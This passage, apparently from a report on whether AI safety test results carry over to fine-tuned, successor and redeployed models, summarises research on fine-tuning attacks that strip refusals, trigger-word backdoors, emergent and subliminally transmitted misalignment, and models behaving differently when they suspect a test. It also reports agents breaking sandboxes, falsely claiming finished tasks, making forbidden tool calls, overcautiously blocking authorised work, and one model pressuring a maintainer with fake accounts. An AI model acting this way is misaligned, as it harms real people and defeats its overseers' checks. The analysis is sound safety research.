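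If good behaviour can spread from one area to others, bad behaviour can too. Jagadeesh and colleagues got the idea for their work from experiments in which models trained to write insecure code began to deceive people and give harmful advice on unrelated subjects. A customer who fine-tunes a model for one narrow task could therefore change its behaviour in areas they never thought to retest.

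## Whether safety results still hold after a model is retrained

Customers usually fine-tune a model to change one thing about it, such as its tone or its knowledge of their products. But fine-tuning can also make the model less safe, so the developer's safety results may not carry over. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. Both became more likely to answer harmful requests, even when the new training data was harmless.

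### Refusals before and after fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. They gave each model these requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 rated every answer for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers that received a 5.

| New training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
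|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5 | 31.8 | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5 | 23.9 | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | – | – | 0 | 18.8 |
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8 | 88.8 | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 0 | 87.3 | 0 | 68.2 |

The "before" figures vary because the experiments used different system prompts, the instructions a model receives ahead of the user's message. The system prompt stayed the same within each experiment.

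The last two rows are deliberate attacks. The attack using openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The "obedient agent" examples contained nothing harmful, but taught the model to call itself an absolutely obedient agent and begin its answers by agreeing. None of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged these examples.

The first three rows apply to an honest customer. Before training on LLaVA-Instruct, Llama-2 gave no answer with the top harm score in 330 attempts. By the rule of three, that result puts the rate for requests of this kind below about 0.9%. After one pass through the new data, the rate was 18.8%, about 20 times that limit.

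Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, in both models and with every harmless dataset. Larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally did more damage, but extra passes through the same data did not always add to it. The researchers suspect this is because overtrained models became worse at answering requests in general, including harmful ones.

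Later studies also found that harmless data can weaken safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) trained Llama-2 and another small model, Mistral-7B, on school mathematics, on judging whether a text is positive or negative, and on computer code. After this training, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded more often. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which only 100 harmless examples severely degraded safety.

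It is hard to tell from reading a dataset how much training on it will weaken a model's safety. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and reports that examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to do the most damage, and that training a model to reason at length could increase the risks further. A customer checking the data for dangerous content would have no reason to remove examples because of their format.

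Medicine is a useful test because its customers have a strong interest in safety. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were fine-tuned from, as controllers of a robot that attends to patients. Medical fine-tuning brought no significant safety benefit overall. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than theirs. For MedGemma, the effect depended on the model's size.

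The paper's explanation is that developers train medical models to answer clinical questions correctly, which rewards compliance and may make the models refuse less often. UltraMedical shows that this doesn't always happen. The average change is close to zero, but some models got worse, and a hospital cannot tell from the general model's test results whether it has bought one of them.

Much of the evidence on retraining with harmless data comes from small open models, and researchers were still using Llama-2 for this work at the end of 2025. The rates in the table are therefore poor predictions for the strongest current models, which could be more or less robust. They do show that a developer's refusal results can stop being true after training that seems unrelated to safety.

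### Narrow training with broad effects

Harmless training data makes a model easier to misuse, but other training can make a model behave badly even when users ask for nothing harmful. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments that inspired Jagadeesh and colleagues, in which models trained only to write code with security holes could then produce statements such as that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

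*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in the control experiments, where models were trained on secure code or on similar insecure code presented as teaching material. The effect therefore seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant that wrote them, since slipping a security hole into an unsuspecting user's program is something a malicious assistant would do.

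*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the experiment on four model families, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 (397 billion weights). The researchers tested three versions of each model: the original, one trained on insecure code, and one trained in the same way on secure code. They asked each version eight open-ended questions 30 times and had GPT-4o score the answers. In all four families, training on insecure code lowered the scores. This partly answers the worry that such results occur only in small or old models.

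In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage from narrow training varied from one test question to another. They could predict some of this variation from the model's internal activity on the same questions before that training. The model's scores after narrow training usually differed significantly from the pretrained model's scores, though there were signs of a positive correlation between the two.

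Together with the regular pattern that Qi and colleagues found across categories, this means that evidence from the old model can help a customer decide where to test the new one most heavily, although it cannot establish that the new model is safe.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the training schedule to look for a version of the model that had learned the narrow task equally well without the broad misbehaviour, but they found no strong examples. A customer whose data happens to contain such a pattern probably can't avoid the side effect by adjusting the training settings.

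### Why refusals are easy to lose

The mathematics of fine-tuning makes the loss of refusals less surprising. Each training example i consists of a system prompt sᵢ, a user's message uᵢ and the answer aᵢ that the customer wants. If θ stands for the model's current weights, fine-tuning looks for the change Δθ that makes this sum as small as possible:

−Σ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here p is the probability that the model gives the wanted answer, so the sum shrinks as the wanted answers become more likely. Nothing in the sum rewards the model for continuing to refuse harmful requests. The model will keep refusing them only if the changes that improve the wanted answers happen not to affect its refusals.

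There is a specific reason why they often don't. A language model writes an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and each token depends on those before it. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

In a second paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues studied Llama-2 and Google's Gemma and found that safety training often mainly affects the first few tokens of a response. A model that begins with "I cannot" will normally go on to refuse, but if it begins with "Sure, here is", it will often provide the harmful content, because safety training did little to change what follows such an opening.

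This explains why the "obedient agent" attack, which trained the model to open with agreement, worked so well without containing a harmful word. Ordinary datasets may have a weaker version of the same effect. Nearly every example in Alpaca is an instruction followed by a helpful answer, so training on it makes helpful openings more likely in general.

A refusal at the start of an answer therefore works inside the model somewhat like the Therac-20's protective circuits. Let a be the probability that the model starts to comply with a harmful request, and h the probability that it then gives the harmful content. If answers that open with a refusal are never harmful, the rate of harmful answers is a × h.

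In an invented example, two models both start to comply 1% of the time (a = 1%). The share of those answers that are harmful, h, is 90% in the first model and 10% in the second. Their rates of harmful answers are 0.9% and 0.1%, so in a test of 330 requests the first would give about three harmful answers and the second probably none. If fine-tuning then raises a to 35% in both, the rates become 31.5% and 3.5%, a large difference between models that looked about equally safe before.

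Testers can measure h directly by writing the first few words of a compliant answer and letting the model continue. If developers published this result alongside the usual refusal rate, customers would learn much more about what fine-tuning could do.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tried to extend the effect of safety training further into the answer by training models in stages. The researchers took 200 unsafe answers and measured how strongly the training suppressed each token. Across three models, total suppression was about three times that of a standard method, and 2.7 times between tokens 20 and 100. The models also resisted unsafe requests better when testers supplied the opening words of the answer. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the deeper refusals would survive another round of fine-tuning.

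*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) also qualifies the "first few tokens" account. It found that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones far beyond the opening, and more clearly as the answer gets longer. The difference is hard to find in the answer's own tokens but becomes clear when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. So a model in the middle of a harmful answer can still carry information that the answer is harmful, even though this information has stopped affecting what it writes.

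Other explanations may also be true. One is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose earlier skills when they learn new ones. Another is the choice of training data. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which He and colleagues selected harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations. Fine-tuning on the selected examples degraded safety. Forgetting alone doesn't explain why the choice of harmless examples should matter so much, so it is probably only part of the explanation.

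### Protections that last longer

If the trouble is that nothing in the sum rewards refusals, an obvious remedy is to add something that does. Qi and colleagues mixed harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, into the data for GPT-3.5 Turbo:

| Customer's data | Safety examples added | Answers with the top harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0 | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | 250 | 21.8% |
| Alpaca | 500 | 19.7% |
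| Alpaca | 1,000 | 22.1% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 0 | 91.8% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 100 | 23.0% |

Mixing in safety examples worked very well against the attack but only moderately with the harmless data. With Alpaca, the harmfulness rate after 1,000 safety examples was no better than after 250, and about four times the original 5.5%. Qi and colleagues had expected some shortfall, because the added examples only gave the model refusals to imitate. OpenAI had made the original model safe through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of many answers guide the training. Adding safety examples is therefore worthwhile for a customer, but it doesn't make the old test results valid again.

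The 2024 paper suggests a more targeted repair, which penalises changes to the probabilities of the first few tokens during fine-tuning. This is meant to keep the refusing openings fixed while the rest of the answer adapts to the customer's task. *Safety Offset Learning* mentions an attack called NOICE that gets around this by training a model to answer harmless requests by first refusing and then complying. The openings stay the same, so the penalty doesn't prevent the attack. Customers who don't intend to attack the model are unlikely to train it this way by accident, so the repair may still suit them.

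All these methods protect refusals, which only mask an ability the model still has. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered text on dangerous subjects out of the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns, to try to keep the model from gaining the ability. The resulting models resisted later fine-tuning much better than models whose safety depended on refusals, because an attacker would have to teach them the missing knowledge from the start.

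Filtering the training data is like correcting the Therac-25's software, while safety training is like adding an interlock that the next engineer can remove. Test results showing that a model lacks some dangerous knowledge should therefore carry over to fine-tuned versions better than results showing that it refuses to share that knowledge, as long as the fine-tuning data doesn't contain it.

Filtering has a narrower use than refusals because it suits harms that depend on rare technical knowledge. Flattering a user, bullying someone or writing a fraudulent letter requires no such knowledge, and nobody could remove every example of these from the text of the internet. Some customers also need the filtered subject for legitimate work, and a user can put a missing document into the prompt. In 2023, Qi and colleagues thought that stricter selection of pretraining data might reduce the scope and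 severity of harmful behaviour but could not rule it out, since models generalise beyond what they were trained on.

### Whether hidden flaws survive

The routine that AECL borrowed kept its fault because copying preserves every line of a program. Retraining changes a model's weights, so a flaw might fade, as refusals can. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested this by training language models to behave harmfully only when the prompt contained a particular trigger. The behaviour persisted through standard safety training.

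Qi and colleagues had shown the year before that an ordinary test can miss such a flaw. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples whose requests all ended in three "magic words", together with 100 examples of refusals. On 330 test requests without the magic words, 4.2% of the model's answers received the top harm score, not far above the original model's 1.8%. When the researchers added the words, the rate was 63.3%. An inspector who didn't know the words would have been in the same position as AECL's engineers after the Tyler accident, who were testing a machine whose fault appeared only when someone typed fast enough.

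A flaw can also pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to it. In experiments by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher model with an unusual trait, such as an obsession with cats, generated sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes picked up the trait, an effect the researchers call subliminal learning. This happened only when the teacher and student shared the same base model, which suggests that the numbers carry traces of the teacher's weights rather than a message any reader could decode.

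The journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that misalignment can pass from one model to another in the same way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code until it was broadly misaligned, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They discarded every sequence that contained any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a student model on the rest. The student could become misaligned too, even though a person inspecting its training data would see only numbers.

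*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general this effect is. LoRA is a cheap and popular way to fine-tune a model. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If the effect depends on LoRA, it is a greater risk for customers who fine-tune this way than for developers who train all the weights.

OpenAI's models showed the effect reliably, but they make it hard to settle whether the LoRA explanation is right. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes OpenAI's fine-tuning service as training all the weights, which would count against it. But the LoRA paper points out that OpenAI gives no details of its procedure.

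Ten training examples can undo a model's refusals, whereas a full course of safety training failed to remove a behaviour that Hubinger and colleagues had implanted. These results are weak evidence that flaws persist better than safety does, because the researchers designed the implanted behaviour to stay hidden, while refusals are visible.

Retraining weakens visible flaws much more easily than hidden ones. The 100 safety examples in the table above prevented most of what the 100 harmful ones would have taught, although the model was trained on both together rather than in sequence. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model that had learned harmful behaviour from a set of images was then trained on harmless data, which weakened the behaviour but did not remove it. In the paper's example, the model's misalignment score on a question about a picture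 fell from 95 to 55. Its answer before the further training was a complete invention about skydiving, and its answer afterwards was judgmental and full of stereotypes.

A better explanation of the difference is how much each behaviour overlaps with the new training data. Ordinary examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change the behaviour it sets off. Refusals are easier to change because training on the openings of helpful answers shifts how the model begins all its answers. On this explanation, a good trait could last as long as a bad one if the new data didn't affect it. For example, a model whose training data was filtered to remove certain knowledge lacks that knowledge until someone supplies it.

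This fits the evidence, but a fair test would give the same model a flaw and a protection of the same kind and then train it further, and none of these experiments did that. In practice, the pessimists may still be right about the flaws that matter most. Developers train against the flaws they find, so those that remain in a finished model will tend to be the ones that ordinary data and tests don't reach. The fault at Tyler lasted through years of use on two machines for much the same reason.

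### From one model to its successor

There is less reason to expect a successor model to have the same refusals or flaws as the old one. Developers publish safety results for each new model, so people can check how similar the results are when models share methods and data.

The largest recent change came in a test in which Anthropic runs its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anyone who relied on the older result would have overestimated the new model's rate more than twelvefold.

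Claude Opus 5.5, which is from a different product line but was released only seven weeks before Mythos 5.2, scored 3.3%. There are too few models to be sure, but when a model was trained may predict its behaviour better than its name does, because models trained around the same time are likely to share the latest training methods.

Part of this improvement, a fall from 39%, could be due to better recognition of tests. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often generated text expressing suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

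Other results changed in the opposite direction. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model between those two, reports less misaligned behaviour overall than in Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It was also less honest under pressure, and more often followed instructions to assert something false if the harm seemed low.

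A single overall verdict can hide such changes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's standard safety results as "broadly comparable" to those of its predecessor, Opus 5. But in longer conversations, the new model did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, without the extra safeguards it applies in production, the model helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model compared and refused malicious requests least often. A police force moving from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 would have reason to worry about different results than a vaccine laboratory making the same change.

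Older evidence can still be useful to a developer who has run the tests again. Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 to judge whether Opus 5.5 could help someone create a new biological weapon. The two differed only modestly across the tests, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that led Anthropic to conclude Mythos 5.1 could not replace scarce human experts. Anthropic could then reuse much of its earlier reasoning because the new measurements showed that the facts behind it still held.

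Findings of risk can reasonably be carried over to a later model on less evidence than findings of safety. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". It said recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain of its assessments. Three weeks later, it kept the higher estimate for Opus 5.5.

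## The same model in a new setting

A customer who never retrains a model avoids these problems, but the developer's safety results may still not carry over. The conditions of use can change even though the model doesn't, as they did when Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4's software. Some of the best evidence on how much this matters comes from hospitals, where researchers can eventually check predictions against patients' records.

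### A sepsis model in different hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves a patient's chances. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* in Healthcare IT News. This first version had fixed weights, so every hospital ran the same model.

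In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 7% of their 38,455 hospitalizations. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the figure at Michigan was 0.63. The model flagged only 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), missing 1,709 of 2,552, while raising alerts in 18% of all hospitalizations.

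Moving the model to a new hospital explains only part of this gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said the two sides defined sepsis differently and that Epic's analysis was not wrong. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the staff could learn nothing new from a high score even when it was accurate.

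A later study, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), separates the effect of the hospital from the effect of the definition by using one definition of sepsis at four American health systems. The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Because the weights and the definition were fixed, most of that difference must come from the patients and the way each hospital works.

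The study's main subject was Epic's second version, released in 2022, which each hospital fine-tunes on its own past patients. It beat the original at all four sites, and Epic's own figures for it, 0.83 to 0.86, were about right. But the results still varied a lot across the 227,091 encounters:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
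| Patients with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The threshold carries over especially badly. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than the intended 60% of cases. The model was also less accurate at Michigan and Oregon, where the data came from large specialist centres with more complicated patients. Every site had fine-tuned the model, so the study can't show how it would perform without fine-tuning.

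Even a model that distinguished sick from healthy patients equally well everywhere would give different results in different hospitals. Let s be the sensitivity, c the share of patients without sepsis whom the model correctly leaves alone, and r the share of patients who have sepsis. The share of flagged patients who really have it is

s × r / [s × r + (1 − c) × (1 − r)]

In Oregon, s was 60%, c was 88% and r was 6.4%, so about one flagged patient in four had sepsis. If the same model worked equally well in a hospital with MetroHealth's rate of 1.8%, only about one in 12 would. Staff there might reasonably start to ignore the alerts.

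An accuracy figure can also describe a different task from the one staff perform. A nurse who gets an alert has to act on a single prediction, but accuracy can be calculated per patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) tested the second version on 31,951 hospitalizations. The AUC was 0.86 with one result per patient but 0.62 with each prediction counted separately.

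*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) found that Epic's other prediction tools also performed worse, and less consistently, in outside studies than in Epic's own.

### The portability trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) named this kind of failure the "portability trap" in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*. People fall into it when they don't see that an algorithm designed for one social context may be misleading or harmful in another. Selbst and colleagues trace it partly to computer science's habit of valuing code that people can reuse anywhere. They were mainly concerned with fairness, and what counts as fair in hiring may not count as fair in a criminal court.

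Both the 2026 sepsis study and the review of Epic's tools recommend that each new user test the tool locally. A big advantage is that a hospital can measure the model's accuracy on its own patients without knowing in advance which of the hospital's peculiarities matter.

But local tests also have limitations. The 2026 study counted a case as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it left out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. The alerts might also have prompted some of those orders, which would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

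Smaller hospitals have trouble collecting enough cases. At MetroHealth's rate, a hospital needs about 5,600 encounters to see 100 sepsis cases, and a sensitivity estimate based on 100 cases is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

Selbst and colleagues' objection applies most strongly to a hospital that checks only a model's accuracy. Staff at the four sites would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis when the model was predicting its onset within the next 12 hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many nurses are on duty and what else they would be doing. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. Local validation is therefore enough to establish how accurate a model is in a particular hospital at a particular time, but a hospital that wants to know whether the model makes patients safer must also study what its staff do with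 the alerts.

A general chatbot is harder to validate this way. The sepsis model makes one kind of prediction, and its users can later check whether it was right. A company's employees may use a chatbot for something new every day without telling anyone.

### From chat to tools

A language model works as an agent when it can use tools, for example to send an email or open a patient's record, instead of only writing answers. Developers have mostly tested refusals in chat. Several studies from 2026 compare the same model in chat and as an agent, and the results are mostly bad.

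In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the small open model Llama 3.1 8B the same harmful requests in two roles. It refused 58% of them as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. The agent's prompt also contained a description of its role, instructions for using tools, and a technical specification of each tool. The researchers added these one at a time and measured how well the model's internal activity still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The specifications weakened this distinction by far the most, mainly because of their format. Adding harmless text of about the same length had little effect.

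This resembles the Ariane case in one way. Nobody would expect the layout of a tool's description to matter for safety, so developers had no reason to write it down as an assumption. As a possible remedy, Pan and colleagues had the model first judge each request using a plain-text description of the tools, which raised the average refusal rate across four models from 24% to 71%.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested five open models on matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. They listed 20 forbidden actions, such as asking for protected data or skipping a required approval, and looked only at harmful requests that a model had refused in chat. The table's last column gives the share of those refused requests for which the model took a forbidden action once it had tools.

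| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Of those, unsafe with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen3 and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, so a customer could not have learned from the chat results which one was safer as an agent. Command R's good result is misleading because the model used a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every time it did, the action was unsafe. A customer who set it up to use tools more often could get a much higher rate of unsafe actions. The tool versions of the requests named particular tools and the chat versions did not, so some of the gap between chat and tool results may come from the wording.

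A model can also refuse a request in its text while carrying it out through a tool call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, over 17,420 runs. All six sometimes wrote a refusal but made the forbidden tool call anyway. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the models to check that each action was authorized. Most of the scenarios were deliberate attempts to manipulate the models, so these counts are weak evidence about ordinary use. But a tester who read only the text would miss the forbidden action, much as the operator at Tyler saw electron mode on the screen while the beam kept its X-ray settings.

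The loss can be much smaller in stronger models. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests about images, with and without tools such as zooming in. Every model's rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools, by 5.7 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 14.6% to 16.8%, Claude Opus 4.7's from 20.8% to 25.5%, and GLM-5V-Turbo's from 38.7% to 51.3%.

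Using the tools seems to have mattered more than what they returned. When the researchers replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture, the failure rate hardly changed (34.0% against 34.2%). Repeating the user's request just before the final answer reduced failures, which fits the researchers' suggestion that a long series of tool results draws attention away from the original request. These tools only helped the models look at pictures, so the study can't show how often the same models would take a harmful action.

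The software around a model also affects how safely it behaves. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks in a basic agent set-up, but over 90% when the set-up included an explicit safety check and gave them the option to refuse. The claim "GPT-5 refuses harmful tasks" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the set-up.

A model can carry too much caution into a new setting. In Yang, Mi and colleagues' *AgentBoundary* (2026), GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorized actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorized tasks that looked risky. A company would be tempted to loosen such an agent's restrictions, and if it did, the 99.5% figure would no longer apply.

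### From one language to another

Safety results carry over better between languages, at least for the strongest models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison of 13 models from 2025 and 2026 in ten languages. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gaps between languages stayed within 1%. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of harmful requests in nine language combinations.

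Pan and colleagues found that the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, refused only 38.6% of harmful tasks when it acted as an agent. The two studies used different requests, so access to tools may not explain the whole difference. Still, a customer who saw only the results for the nine combinations could easily conclude that the model's refusals were reliable in every setting.

In their main study, Lee and colleagues used 1,235 tasks about national security and public safety, 739 of them adapted from an earlier benchmark, and varied the language and the country separately. The models generally gave less harmful answers in Korean than in English, although the researchers had expected a Korean setting to make harmful answers more likely. Tests in English would therefore have overstated the danger to Korean users. When the researchers removed the manipulative framing and asked directly, closed models'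 answers were only slightly less harmful in Korean than in English, and open models' answers were more harmful in Korean. Whether English tests overstate or understate the danger can therefore depend on how testers phrase their questions.

Other studies found weaker protection outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), in which people checked the answers, reports that safeguards in other languages tended to be slightly weaker than in English, with the gap varying by type of harm. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) covered 23 languages and found that models refused less often in those with less training data. The models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests in nearly all of these languages, but the difference did not lead to a refusal.

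A model can also refuse too often in some languages. *HealMed* (2026) put legitimate medical questions to four models in nine languages. GPT-4o declined 0.44% of them overall but 2% in Zulu (eight of 400 questions). The newer GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% overall. The problem seems to be shrinking, although the overall rate could hide a higher one in Zulu.

### From testing to use

Even a customer who uses a model exactly as its developer intended is moving it to a new setting, because the conditions of use differ from those of the developer's tests. AECL's engineers missed the Tyler fault because they made edits too slowly to trigger it. A skilled operator's fast typing or students' unusual corrections could set it off.

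Unlike the Therac-25's program, a language model can detect signs that a situation is artificial and react to them. If it behaves better as a result, the test results will not describe its behaviour in use.

Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96% of cases. The tests therefore rarely showed how the model behaves without that suspicion. The finding does not show that the suspicion changed the model's behavior, or that the model would be less suspicious in real use.

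A little algebra shows why both of those matter. Let t be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, and u the share in real use. Let b be its rate of misbehaviour when it is suspicious, and g the rate when it isn't. Then

rate in use − rate in tests = (t − u) × (g − b)

The difference is zero if the model is equally suspicious in tests and in use, or if suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour. Otherwise it can be large. Suppose t is 96%, u is 10%, b is 1% and g is 10% (the last three figures are invented). The model would misbehave in about 1.4% of test runs but 9.1% of runs in use. Running more tests of the same kind would help very little, since the model would be unsuspicious in only 40 of every 1,000 runs. Even if it behaved well in all 40, g could still be as high as 7.5% by the rule of three.

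In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told in their instructions that they were serving real users still indicated that they were in a test 15% to 55% of the time. So models may suspect a test fairly often in real use too, which would make the tests less misleading. But researchers wrote these prompts, and real conversations may look more convincing.

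Evidence about whether suspicion changes behaviour is mixed:

- On the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes adding one sentence to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of its behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took forbidden shortcuts in 7% of runs instead of 34%. The earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and the author calls it very tentative.
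- An Anthropic system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that suppressing one internal signal of being tested moderately increased a model's misaligned behaviour.
- Knecht and colleagues (2026), whom *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites, found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they wrote that they were being tested.

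These results are compatible, because what a model writes about being tested may be a poor guide to the signals that affect its behaviour, and models clearly differ. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. The 43% figure is closer to what a customer needs to know than the 96%. But cheema objects that Anthropic hardly discusses whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, and without that information nobody can estimate g − b.

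*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether some newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

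That dispute followed a July 2026 incident in which a model apparently made the opposite mistake. AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how, in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

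Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, so we can't conclude that it would have behaved well if it had known the people were real.

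Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. This seems right, because a model that can mistake real people for part of a test may behave the same way in deployment as it does in tests. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested, because the suspicion may have caused it.

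## When the protections around a model are removed or weaken

AECL's engineers knew that they had left out the Therac-20's protective circuits, but users of an AI model may not know when they have lost a protection, because some of the things that keep a model from doing harm are easy to overlook and can disappear without anyone deciding to remove them.

### What can do an interlock's work

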